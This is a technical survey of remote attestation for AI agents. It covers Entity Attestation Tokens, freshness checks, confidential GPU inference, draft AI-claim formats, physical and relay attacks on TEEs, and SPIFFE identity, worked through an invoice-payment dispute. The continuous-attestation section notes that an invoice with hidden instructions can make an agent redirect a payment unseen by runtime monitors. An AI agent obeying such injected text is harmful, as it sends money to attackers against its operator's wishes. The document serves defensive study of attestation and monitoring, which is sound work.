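RFC 9334 leaves the format of evidence open. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines one, and became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9711, in April 2025. An EAT is a JWT or a CWT with additional claims about a device or a piece of software. CWTs, the CBOR form, use numbers instead of claim names, so "eat_nonce" becomes 10 and "dbgstat" becomes 263. A token in one form can contain a token in the other. Both evidence and attestation results can be EATs.

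An attestation token differs from a login token mostly in its key. An operator sets up a login key for a user or service, whereas a manufacturer installs an attestation key in a particular device.

| Claim | What it reports | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | The checker's random value | Needs at least 64 bits of randomness; may hold several values when several parties check the token |
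| ueid | A permanent serial number, unique worldwide | Lets anyone who receives tokens track the device; "sueids" are substitutes that can change, for example on resale |
| oemid, hwmodel, hwversion | Maker, model and version of the hardware | The model number means nothing without the maker's |
| oemboot | Whether the device started only software that its maker authorised | Cannot be true if the owner can replace the operating system |
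| dbgstat | Whether debugging facilities are on, in five levels | A submodule must report its own status |
| manifests | A software list written by the software's maker | Describes what should be there |
| measurements | Digests and similar data that the device computed itself | Describes what was there when the device looked |
| measres | The outcome of comparing measurements with reference values | Not an overall verdict |
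| dloas | Links to certifications that the device has received | The verifier usually adds it |
| submods | Claims or whole tokens from parts of the device | Parts inherit nothing from the outer token |
| eat_profile | An identifier for the rules that the token follows | Whoever wrote the profile may never have published it |

A separate claim for debug status is useful because a debugger with system-wide access can inspect or change a program's memory after the attester has measured it. The claim has five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled-fully-and-permanently", at which even the manufacturer cannot debug the device. The middle level, "disabled-since-boot", means that debugging has been off since the machine started, but someone could still turn it on later.

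A subsystem with its own attestation key, such as a separate security chip, can put its own signed token inside the outer one under "submods". Lundblade and colleagues explain that sending the two tokens side by side would be weaker, because an attacker could swap in a good report from another device. The "dloas" claim lets a hardware report point to a certification body's approval, so one token can hold both kinds of attestation described earlier.

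EAT defines what claims mean but does not specify how hard they must be to fake. A phone app may sign its own EATs without special hardware. The standard requires that a ueid never change, but sets no level of protection against tampering with it. To judge how far to trust a claim, a receiver has to know how the vendor protects the signing key and collects the data, not just that the product supports EAT.

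### Why an EAT needs a profile

Two products can both follow RFC 9711 and still fail to exchange a token, for example if the company's server sends CBOR tokens and the verifier the company bought reads only JSON. The standard leaves open whether to send JSON or CBOR, which signature algorithms to use, how the receiver finds the right key, which format the measurements take and how to prove freshness.

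Unlike that failure, a missing or unknown claim can go unnoticed, because no claim is mandatory and a receiver normally ignores claims it does not recognize. One of the standard's own sample tokens contains a claim named "secboot", which the standard never defines; the other samples have "oemboot". A receiver that followed the rules would skip "secboot", report no error, and have no information about how the device started.

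A profile is a document that settles these choices for one use. Lundblade and colleagues list twelve matters that it should address. Profiles can be full or partial, and only a full profile may appear in the eat_profile claim. Under a full profile, every complying receiver can decode and verify any token from a complying sender and check that it is fresh.

The EAT specification also defines one complete profile, for small devices. It requires CBOR, the COSE_Sign1 envelope, and a new nonce for every request. The sender picks one of three signature algorithms, and the receiver must accept all three. The receiver finds the key from a key identifier or from the ueid. The only claim this profile requires is the nonce, so a device could comply while reporting nothing about its software. The payment service would need a stricter profile that requires the measurements and the debug status. That profile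 would need a new identifier, since even one extra required claim makes a different profile.

Profiles are easy to create because nobody has to register or publish them. I suspect this also makes it easy for each vendor to keep its own, in which case a verifier needs separate work to support each one.

### Appraising one token line by line

Here is an illustrative payload for the invoice agent's server, before signing. The agent runs in its own virtual machine, which appears in the payload as a submodule.

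```
{
  "eat_profile": "https://pay.example/eat/agent-host-1",
  "eat_nonce":   "q7Zk1xVb9TnE4sRw",
  "iat":         1773756118,
  "ueid":        "AR4nV0xkP2mT9sLqW8bYh3E",
  "oemid":       64242,
  "dbgstat":     "disabled-since-boot",
  "submods": {
    "agent-vm": {
      "swname":       "invoice-agent",
      "swversion":    ["1.8.2"],
      "dbgstat":      "disabled-since-boot",
      "measurements": [[258, "pgBm…"]]
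    }
  }
}
```

The iat claim gives the time of signing, 14:01:58 UTC on 17 March 2026. The number 258 means the measurement is in CoSWID format, a standard compact list of software files. The string after it, shortened here, decodes to an entry with the image's digest.

Suppose that on another day a developer starts the unreviewed "hotfix" build in the same virtual machine, with debugging switched on. The server produces a second token with a new nonce and time.

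| Line | The verifier's check | Approved build | "Hotfix" build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made by a key that the chip maker has endorsed | Pass | Pass |
| eat_profile | A profile that the verifier supports | Pass | Pass |
| eat_nonce | Equal to the nonce sent for this request | Pass | Pass |
| iat | No more than 30 seconds old | Pass | Pass |
| ueid | On the list of the company's payment servers | Pass | Pass |
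| oemid | The same maker as in the endorsement | Pass | Pass |
| dbgstat, server | Off since the server started | Pass | Pass |
| swname, swversion | An approved release | Pass: 1.8.2 | Pass: still labelled 1.8.2 |
| dbgstat, agent-vm | Off since the virtual machine started | Pass | Fail: "enabled" |
| measurements | Digest among the reference values | Pass: 9c41… | Fail: e07b… |

The second token has a valid signature because the hardware accurately reported a bad state. A checker that verified only the signature would accept it. The version label doesn't reveal the problem either, because the developer never changed it. A verifier that read only the outer debug status would miss the debugger, which is why EAT makes each submodule report its own debug status.

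The verifier must then send its results to the payment service. It can do so in another EAT, with a "measres" claim that lists the result of each comparison as success, fail, not-run or absent. A payment service that refuses only on "fail" would still pay on "absent" or "not-run", even though "not-run" can mean that the verifier ran out of memory.

A worse problem arises if the image is right but the debugger is on. The measres claim covers only comparisons with reference values, so it would still indicate success. The payment service would learn about the debugger only if the verifier also forwarded the debug status. EAT sets no rules for what a verifier must check or forward, and Lundblade and colleagues leave each relying party to understand its verifier's policy.

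They suggest that a relying party might partly trust a device and allow payments only up to a limit. For example, the payment service could let a server with no fresh attestation spend up to 200 euros and send the 4,800 euro order to a person.

### Proving that the evidence is fresh

Someone who saved the first token could send it again after starting the hotfix build, and every claim about the software would still pass. RFC 9711 therefore requires every use of EAT to include a defence against replay, and Birkholz and colleagues describe three.

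With timestamps, the attester signs the time along with its claims, and the verifier accepts the evidence if

time of appraisal − time of signing < threshold.

In the example, this is 14:01:59 minus 14:01:58, or one second, against a threshold of 30 seconds. The method needs no extra messages, but the clocks must roughly agree and the verifier must be able to trust the attester's clock. Many TEEs have no clock inside the protected area. They would have to use the host's clock, which a dishonest administrator could set two hours ahead to collect a token for later use.

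A nonce avoids this problem, since only the verifier needs a clock. If the evidence contains the nonce, the attester must have signed it after the verifier generated the nonce. This takes an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent. The nonce also shows that the evidence was recent only to someone who knows when the verifier issued it. This matters for the dispute because the supplier, reading the saved token weeks later, cannot date the nonce, which to it is a random string. The supplier would need a signed time from a verifier it trusts, or some outside record that fixes the date.

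The passport model needs a second nonce. The verifier's nonce shows that the evidence was fresh when the verifier evaluated it, but the payment service sees only the result, perhaps an hour later. The payment service therefore sends the server its own nonce. This nonce can't be added to the result, which the verifier has already signed, so the server signs it with a key that the verifier vouches for in the result and returns it with the result.

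Epoch identifiers suit large fleets of machines. A distributor periodically sends everyone a new identifier. Attesters put the latest one in their evidence, and verifiers accept the current one and perhaps a few before it, to allow for slow networks. No participant has to store a nonce for each request, and only the distributor needs a clock. But everyone depends on the distributor's messages, and an attacker who can alter them could freeze all participants in one epoch. Signing the messages prevents this, and numbering them reveals gaps and reordering. An attacker can still delay the messages, so that a verifier accepts old evidence as fresh after the attester has been compromised.

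### From the measurement to the payment

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. Suppose the server computed the digest of the agent's image when the agent started, at 08:00:00, and the verifier sent its nonce at 14:01:56. The verifier appraises the evidence at 14:01:59, three seconds after it sent the nonce, so the signature is fresh. To judge the age of the digest itself, Birkholz and colleagues add the time that the attester held the value before signing:

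(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold.

That gives 3 seconds plus 6 hours, 1 minute and 58 seconds. The verifier has to trust the attester for the second part, since only the attester knows when it took the measurement.

Whether six hours is too long depends on what could have changed in that time. If nobody can alter the program in memory, the morning's digest is as good as a new one. The digest doesn't cover a list of supplier accounts that the agent loaded at noon, unless the server measured that list too. Exploiting a bug in the running agent also leaves the digest of the image file unchanged.

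A second gap opens after the appraisal. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces evidence, and that freshness rules can only narrow the interval. In the background-check example the interval is a second or two, but under the passport model it can be much longer. If the verifier issues a result at 13:30 that is valid for an hour, and someone switches on a debugger at 13:40, the payment service will still accept the result at 14:02. A shorter lifetime reduces the exposure but gives the verifier more work. A relying party should also compare the expiry time with the time of the payment, since it may have checked the result when the connection opened, long before the order arrived.

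### The companion formats at the end of 2026

EAT covers the evidence and can express simple results. A working system also has to deliver reference values to the verifier and state verdicts in a form that different relying parties understand. The IETF's RATS group has a document for each job, and the two were at very different stages in late November 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*.

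| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Tokens for evidence and results | Proposed Standard since April 2025 |
| Conceptual Message Wrapper, CMW (RFC 9999) | A labelled wrapper for any RATS message | Proposed Standard since July 2026 |
| RATS Endorsements | Further explanation of endorsements and reference values | Approved as informational; waiting for publication |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, CoRIM | A format for reference values and endorsements | Working-group last call, version 12 |
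| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions, AR4SI | Verdicts | Working-group draft, version 11 |
| EAT Attestation Results, EAR | Verdicts in the form of an EAT | Working-group draft, version 6 |
| Epoch Markers | Epoch identifiers | Working-group draft, version 9 |

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines a wrapper that lets the payment service pass on evidence from different kinds of hardware without containing a parser for each. The wrapper is a list of the content's type, the content itself and, if the type is ambiguous, a number for the kind of message. For example, in ["application/eat+jwt", "…", 4], the 4 stands for evidence. An attestation result would have 8. The payment service reads the type and any number, then forwards the content.

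Several wrapped messages can form a collection. A data-centre server, for example, may have separate components that measure its main processor, network card and graphics processor, each producing its own report. The wrapper adds no protection of its own, so if nothing binds the reports together, an attacker can replace the report from a compromised part with a clean one from another machine. The standard therefore requires a cryptographic link between them, such as a signature over the whole collection or a shared nonce.

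CoRIM would give chip makers and software vendors a common way to deliver reference values. Without it, a verifier needs a separate arrangement with each supplier. The endorsements document does not solve this problem because it does not aim to define a message format, according to its abstract in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Last call is the final round of comments within the working group, so CoRIM still needs the IETF leadership's approval, and then editing. The editing can take months. The leadership approved the wrapper on 8 December 2025, and it appeared as an RFC on 14 July 2026, according to IETF's *RATS Conceptual Messages Wrapper (CMW)*. Individual drafts already describe CoRIM profiles for Intel and Arm hardware.

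The verdict formats are further from completion, and their absence affects relying parties most. EAT's own measres claim cannot express an overall judgement, as the debugger case showed. A company that wants passports many relying parties can read would have to build on the AR4SI and EAR drafts, which may still change. For now, it is easier to use a background check with a single verifier, because only the company's own payment service has to understand the output.

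## Attesting the model and the hardware it runs on

The token in the invoice example carried the digest of the agent's image, which doesn't cover the language model's weights. The model also runs on a separate chip, a graphics processor (GPU), with its own memory and firmware. A verifier that accepted the token could identify the program that sent the payment order, but it couldn't identify the model that read the account number off the invoice or detect whether someone in control of the server had altered that model.

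To prevent such alterations, chip makers offer trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-isolated areas that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. On servers the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protected area to the GPU.

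### One attested inference

Suppose the company rents a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA GPU, and runs an open-weight model on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the hardware side of such a server. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a verifier should check. The framework is a review draft from two companies and MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government.

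1. The processor starts the confidential VM, encrypts its memory with keys that the host never holds, and records a digest of the software it loaded.
2. The GPU boots into confidential mode. From then on, the two chips encrypt the traffic between them.
3. An inference server, the program that runs the model, loads the weights inside the VM, computes their digest and puts it into the processor's evidence.
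4. The verifier sends a nonce. The processor signs its evidence, which Intel calls a quote, and the GPU signs a separate report with a key that traces back to NVIDIA.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, the firmware versions, the debug status and the GPU's mode. It compares the digests with its reference values. For the weights, the reference value is the root digest that the model's publisher signed.
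6. The payment service receives the verdict and pays or refuses.

Spina and colleagues tie the two reports together by requiring the GPU's nonce to be a fixed function of the inputs to the processor's nonce, such as the verifier's random value and the digest of the server's public key. The verifier recomputes the GPU's nonce and rejects any GPU report that contains a different one. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight reports, and the whole machine fails attestation if any of them fails.

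The shared nonce alone does not prove that the GPU is in the same server, so the verifier also relies on the software in the VM, which fetched the report from the GPU attached to it. The verifier trusts that software because the processor measured it. Anyone who can forge the processor's evidence can therefore undermine the GPU's evidence too.

The two reports may also reach the verifier by different routes. The verifier can check an Intel quote itself, using Intel's public root certificate. GPU evidence may arrive as a token from an online service that NVIDIA runs, so the verifier has to trust NVIDIA as a service operator as well as a chip maker. Spina and colleagues ask that every deployment disclose which kind of route each piece of evidence took, because a supplier in a dispute may accept fewer intermediaries than the company does.

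A standard format for the GPU's evidence may follow. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines an EAT that carries a device's measurements, certificates and nonces, either alone or inside the server's own token. The format also covers older devices that cannot attest. These need supply only their vendor and product numbers, with no signature of their own, so a verifier has to treat the two cases very differently. On 22 July 2026, the RATS working group's chairs asked for views on adopting the draft. Because one verifier rarely holds reference values for every chip, the group is also working on ways to split the appraisal among several verifiers. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference noted that composite evidence may therefore need composite results, which relying parties must then be able to interpret.

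### Where the model's digest comes from

Neither the processor nor the GPU measures the model. The processor's launch digest covers the software that started the VM, and the GPU reports its own type, firmware, driver version and mode. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how the inference server computes a digest of the weights and adds it to the evidence. The server can write the digest to the quote's field for caller data, to one of the processor's run-time registers, or to the log Linux keeps of the files it has measured.

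The hardware attests to the server's code, and the server's code attests to the weights. In *Attestable Audit* the server is open source, so a verifier can confirm that it hashes the weights it loads. If outsiders could not read the code, they would have to take the company's word that the digest matched those weights.

The paper also covers vendors who keep their weights secret. An audit program running in a TEE tests the weights and issues a certificate that ties their digest to a result, such as a score for resisting prompt injection (text that tricks a model into obeying an attacker). The relying party finds the certificate that matches the digest in the server's evidence and learns the score without receiving the model. Vendors usually just sign claims like this, so the certificate is stronger evidence, though the score is only as informative as the benchmark.

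Because hashing very large weight files would delay start-up, Spina and colleagues propose storing the weights under authenticated encryption and releasing the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Decryption then reveals any change to the weights. They call this assurance equivalent to hashing, which is true for the company because it knows what it encrypted. But successful decryption shows the supplier only that somebody with the key produced the file. The framework also recommends recording a digest as evidence, and that digest would matter more than the decryption in a dispute.

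Many companies call a provider's model over the internet instead of running one themselves. They have no weights to hash, so the provider would have to run the procedure above and pass on the evidence. Without that evidence, these companies can report only the name the provider sells the model under.

### What confidential mode costs

Published measurements of how much confidential mode slows a GPU differ by more than a factor of ten. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that it reduced the throughput of NVIDIA's H100 by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less with larger batches and inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports much larger losses on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid tested the more recent B200.

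| Study | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Inference | 4–8% of throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% of throughput; 21.8% longer wait for the first word |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% of throughput; 27.8% longer wait for the first word |
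| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Inference | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | Inference | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, calculated by dividing the difference between the ordinary and confidential results by the confidential result. The table uses the same raw numbers but divides by the ordinary result.

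Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown in confidential mode to communication, since the GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed. The encrypted command channel increases the time the processor takes to hand the GPU a piece of work from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Their synthetic test needed about 181 such hand-overs for every step of text generation, and a step took 2,644 microseconds in ordinary mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. The slower hand-overs account for only about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds lost, so the explanation is incomplete. Recording the whole step in advance, so that the processor no longer submitted the pieces one by one, nearly closed the gap, with times of 2,500 microseconds in ordinary mode and 2,589 in confidential mode.

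This helps explain the wide spread, because the studies used different serving software, which determines how often the chips communicate. Measurement errors add to the spread. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16 per cent performance loss for a workload that really lost 2 per cent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, although they publish the high ones too.

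The tuned results may understate the penalty for the invoice agent, which reads several pages and writes out a few fields. Long inputs with short answers are among the cases in which Asad and Grunseid saw penalties of 30 to 40 per cent. A company that pays a few hundred invoices a day would hardly notice. The B200 figures exclude the time for attestation itself and for starting the VM.

### Three proposals for AI claims

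EAT has no claims designed for models, training data or an agent's permissions. Three individual drafts would add some, but each has passed its stated expiry date: *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) in December 2025, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) on 27 August 2026, and *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) on 2 September 2026.

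The claims look alike in a token, but they are backed in different ways. In the table, "measured software" means a program inside the TEE computes the value and the hardware has measured that program. "Issuer" means someone writes down the value and signs it.

| Draft | Claims | What they report | What stands behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messous | ai-model-hash, model-arch-digest | Digests of the weights and of the model's structure | Measured software, if the TEE computes them; otherwise the issuer |
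| Messous | input-policy-digest | Digest of the rules on what the agent may take in | The same; says nothing about whether the agent obeys the rules |
| Messous | ai-model-id, owner-id | Names of the model and the responsible party | Issuer |
| Messous | training-data-id, training-geo-region, dp-epsilon | Dataset, countries of origin, strength of a privacy technique used in training | Issuer |
| Messous | data-retention-policy, capabilities, allowed-apis, allowed-slice-types | How long data is kept, what the agent can do, which services and network types it may use | Issuer |
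| Messous | ai-sbom-ref | Pointer to a list of the agent's software components | Issuer |
| Huang | agent_id, agent_capabilities, capability_version, policy_constraints | Name, planning methods, tools, limits on data access | Issuer |
| Huang | model_fingerprint | A hash or an identifier of the model | Issuer; the draft describes no measurement |
| Huang | dynamic_proof | Answer to a challenge, or an outside validation | Undefined |
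| Huang | submodules, endorsements | Signed tokens for parts of the agent; a registry's signature | Issuer, or another issuer |
| Tsyrulnikov | model_hash, request_hash, response_hash, with an optional note of the hashing method | Digests of the weights, the input and the output | Measured software |
| Tsyrulnikov | enclave_measurements, attestation_doc_hash | Copies of the hardware's registers; digest of the hardware-signed document | Hardware, once the verifier has checked that document |
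| Tsyrulnikov | sequence_number, execution_time_ms, memory_peak_mb | Position in the session, duration, memory use | Measured software |
| Tsyrulnikov | model_id, model_version, policy_version, security_mode | Labels | Issuer |

Only enclave_measurements contains values that a chip measured. A machine running the model could not measure the claims about training, because the training happened earlier and elsewhere. To check those claims, a verifier would need the provenance records that the training platform signed.

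Messous and colleagues say that, unlike Huang's, their draft's claims are measurable and cryptographically verifiable. This is true of the digests, but their list of capabilities is text that the issuer supplies, much like Huang's. The draft is also inconsistent about who reports the model's digest. In one passage, a trusted parent, the TEE, reports it instead of the agent. In the accompanying example, it is in a part of the token that the agent's operator signs, which in the invoice dispute would be the company. The draft recommends tying the claims to hardware, but only "where available". It also assigns the number -44 to the hash function SHA-384, while the official registry gives that number to SHA-512, so a verifier that followed the draft could reject every honest token.

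Huang's draft cites the wrong RFC for EAT. More seriously, a verifier could check all the signatures and learn only that a registry had accepted the agent's description of itself. That may still be of some use, like a trade association's membership list, when an agent picks another agent to work with.

Tsyrulnikov's receipt is the most useful of the three for the dispute because it concerns one inference rather than the agent in general. (It is unrelated to SCITT's receipts, which prove that a log contains a statement.) The supplier says its invoice did not carry the account ending 3317. If the company kept the text it sent to the model and the text it got back, an expert could recompute both digests and compare them with those in the signed receipt. If 3317 appears in the input, somebody changed the invoice before the model saw it. If it appears only in the output, the model made the mistake.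 *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) outlines a similar set of signatures that also covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that govern the model.

Producing a receipt takes about 37 microseconds of cryptography on an ordinary cloud server, and Tsyrulnikov's company had working versions on three cloud platforms in February 2026. The draft is frank about its gaps:

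- It recommends, but does not define, a link between the signing key and the TEE. Without that link, anyone who holds the key can sign receipts outside the TEE.
- It leaves the verifier to obtain and check the hardware-signed document.
- On Amazon's Nitro platform the timestamp comes from the host's clock, which the operator controls.

The format also has no field for a GPU's measurements, although one of the three test platforms had a GPU, and verifiers must reject any claim the format does not list. It copies only two of the four run-time registers in Intel's TDX, so a model digest recorded in either of the others appears only in the hardware-signed document.

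### Checking a long-running agent again

A single check at start-up leaves the invoice agent unchecked for the six hours before its payment. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) add in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that most attestation covers only a few components, which a clever attacker can exploit to mislead the relying party. MITRE's framework addresses both problems. It sorts evidence into three layers: the platform (chips and firmware), the image (the software and model files), and the runtime (what the machine is doing now). By default, a collector inside the confidential VM gathers runtime evidence every 60 seconds. It takes digests of sensitive parts of the operating system kernel and compares new programs and outgoing connections with lists of permitted ones.

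An appraiser, also inside the VM or next to it, judges this evidence as pass, alert or fail. After a fail, the key service withdraws the machine's keys and the operator deploys a new machine. With the default interval, a machine that stops reporting for two minutes also fails. If an intruder opened a command shell on the company's server at 13:40, the shell should appear in the evidence by 13:41, well before the payment at 14:02.

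Agents are harder to cover than ordinary programs, as Spina and colleagues largely concede. Inference software is often written in Python, which can load or generate code as it runs, and the measurements are best at detecting compiled programs. The framework would take a digest of an agent's system prompt and safety filters when they load, and check that the agent draws its documents only from registered sources. But an invoice with hidden instructions can make an agent redirect a payment without starting a new program or contacting an unfamiliar address, because the payment service is a permitted connection. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside their scope, along with attacks that change only data, such as one altered line in a list of supplier accounts. For now, they also leave monitoring a model for changes in its behaviour to other tools.

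The framework's appraiser also suits the company better than the supplier. Raw evidence never leaves the protected area, which protects the company's secrets and saves bandwidth, but an outsider receives only verdicts and cannot redo the appraisal. Spina and colleagues reduce this problem by having the platform's vendor set the reference values for the kernel, which the company cannot override. They also suggest including a digest of the appraiser's settings in the evidence.

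MITRE's two partners, Fr0ntierX and Invary, sell products for this kind of monitoring, so the framework is likely to favour it. On its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* page, MITRE described the release as a learning phase and accepted comments until 31 August 2026.

Models on phones and other personal devices call for a cheaper method. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes that a timer in the TEE interrupt the model every so many words and copy a few randomly chosen layers inside to check them for a watermark. If someone had replaced one layer of 32 and each round checked 4, a round would miss it with probability 28/32. After 20 independent rounds the chance of escaping notice would be

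(28/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.07,

assuming that the check always recognises a replaced layer. Such a scheme protects a developer's model from tampering, but it doesn't cover the program around it.

The IETF has begun to discuss agents but has not yet adopted a document about them. In November 2025, participants proposed an AI-agent use case to the SEAT group and described the agent's trusted software as highly dynamic, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT* records. This is the central difficulty, because attestation compares a machine with values known in advance, and an agent that installs tools and writes its own code has no fixed state to compare. In July 2026, a reminder on the RATS mailing list (IETF, 2026) mentioned a side meeting in Vienna on "Remote Attestation Challenges for AI Agents", though such meetings are informal and make no decisions. The working group held its official session two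 days after the reminder, and IETF's *RATS Agenda* (2026) included the device profile for GPUs but no profile for agents.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Repeating a check does not help if an attacker can forge the evidence. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server and cheap equipment. A team led from KU Leuven developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and, with the security company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. All three attacks affect SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine.

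| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About 50 dollars | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Reading and writing of protected memory on SGX; on SEV-SNP, an altered virtual machine that still passed attestation |
| WireTap | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | A server's attestation key |
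| TEE.fail | Under 1,000 dollars | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's checks rated as trustworthy |

A stolen attestation key is worse than a single broken machine, because its holder can sign evidence for software running outside any TEE. TEE.fail used such keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode as well, running AI workloads without protection while the evidence indicated they were protected. The attack did not need to break the GPU because, as the account of the shared nonce showed, a verifier trusts the link between GPU and VM on the basis of its trust in the processor.

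Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. AMD said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail, and Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. This matches the vendors' documentation, but marketing for confidential computing often promises protection even from the machine's operator.

Standards authors have mostly taken the same position. Spina and colleagues list physical attacks as out of scope and leave them to the cloud provider's physical security. Tsyrulnikov's draft assumes correct hardware and defines no way to revoke a compromised platform. But the RATS group's July agenda included two drafts on evidence of a machine's location, which could help a verifier prefer servers in guarded data centres.

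How much this matters depends on who owns the building. If the company runs its agent in a large provider's data centre, an attack would require help from the provider's staff, who have little to gain from a supplier's 4,800 euros. If the server is in the company's own basement, the company whose honesty is in question also has physical access to the hardware, so the supplier should trust the hardware's signature little more than the company's own. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip can be deceived through the most poorly guarded one, so it should accept only listed machines in places it has reason to trust.

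### Relay attacks on attested connections

Genuine evidence can also describe the wrong machine. The payment service receives the order over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. TLS identifies the other end by its key but does not show what software runs there. Attestation fills this gap only if the service can tell that the attested machine is the one at the other end. In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a sound TEE while an impostor handles the traffic. The impostor could read confidential data or, in the invoice case, send orders that the payment service attributes to the approved agent.

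Attestation evidence can be produced before, during or after the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. Sardar (2026) compared what each option requires. Producing evidence before the handshake leaves TLS unchanged but requires changes at certificate authorities. Producing it during the handshake requires invasive changes to TLS. Producing it afterward requires no changes to either and puts the work in the application.

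Sardar and others in the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, used formal analysis, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for flaws. In March 2026 Sardar reported to an IETF meeting that the example implementations he had examined, which attest during the handshake, were vulnerable to relay attacks. They included Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the consortium's own prototype, and a system for Meta's AI that the security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed extensively. An IETF draft on attestation in TLS had the same flaw. The slides do not estimate the cost of an attack or report any case of one in use. Sardar concluded that attestation during the handshake is unsuitable for standardisation and proposed attesting afterwards.

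MITRE's framework is less strict and permits attestation during the handshake if the implementer documents the defences against relaying. In every case the evidence must be fresh and must contain a commitment to the public key of the TLS connection, which the client compares with the key it sees. The comparison fails whenever something between the client and the TEE decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, as many load balancers and web firewalls do, because the client then sees the intermediary's key instead of the TEE's. Spina and colleagues say that this affects most real deployments. They suggest load balancers that pass the encrypted connection through untouched, or a second encrypted channel inside the first that ends in the TEE.

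The IETF set up SEAT to standardise the combination of attestation and secure connections. At its November 2025 session, the responsible area director declined to rule out any design before the group had discussed its use cases. The group has since adopted *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), an informational draft dated July 2026 on what a solution should achieve. Until there is a protocol, a company that wants its payment service to accept only attested agents has to choose its own method of binding attestation to the connection, and the reviewed system at Meta suggests that an ordinary security audit may not catch a bad choice.

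## Workload identity: SPIFFE, SPIRE and their use for agents

Attestation identifies software by its digest, and the invoice agent's digest changes with every release. The payment service needs a stable name for the agent in rules such as "the invoice agent may pay up to 5,000 euros". SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, a name and a credential that proves it. The name stays the same when the company updates the program or moves it to another server. In the supplier's dispute, the credential could distinguish the invoice agent from another program that had the same password.

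### Names, trust domains and SVIDs

A SPIFFE ID is a URI with two parts. The invoice agent's might be

spiffe://pay.example/finance/invoice-agent

Here "pay.example" is the trust domain, the set of programs whose names one authority vouches for. The rest is a path that the company chooses freely. Anyone can type an ID, so a program proves its own with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which the trust domain's authority signs. Receivers check the SVID with the authority's public keys, which SPIFFE calls the trust bundle. Nobody has to register a trust domain, so another firm could also call its own pay.example, and receivers could tell the two apart only by their signing keys.

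SPIFFE's two long-standing kinds of SVID behave differently when someone steals them.

- An X.509-SVID is a certificate that contains the SPIFFE ID and a public key. The program keeps the private key. When two programs connect, each shows its certificate and proves that it holds the key, an arrangement known as mutual TLS. A copied certificate is useless without the key.
- A JWT-SVID is a signed token that names the program, the intended recipient and an expiry time. It passes through proxies that would break a mutual TLS connection. But anyone who copies it can use it with that recipient until it expires.

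Programs get their SVIDs from the Workload API, a local interface that is usually a socket. They send no password, because a password for fetching credentials would also need safe storage. Instead, the service behind the API checks with the operating system which process is calling and uses that to decide which SVIDs to return. The API also delivers replacement SVIDs and updated trust bundles.

Programs in different organisations can verify each other through SPIFFE federation, in which two trust domains exchange their bundles. If the company federates with its bank, the invoice agent can check that it has reached spiffe://bank.example/payments/api, and the bank can check the agent's name. Each side uses the other's keys only for names in the other's domain, so the bank's authority cannot sign for a program in pay.example. Administrators have to arrange each federation. At the IETF meeting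 in Vienna in July 2026, two engineers proposed a published metadata document from which one domain could look up another's keys.

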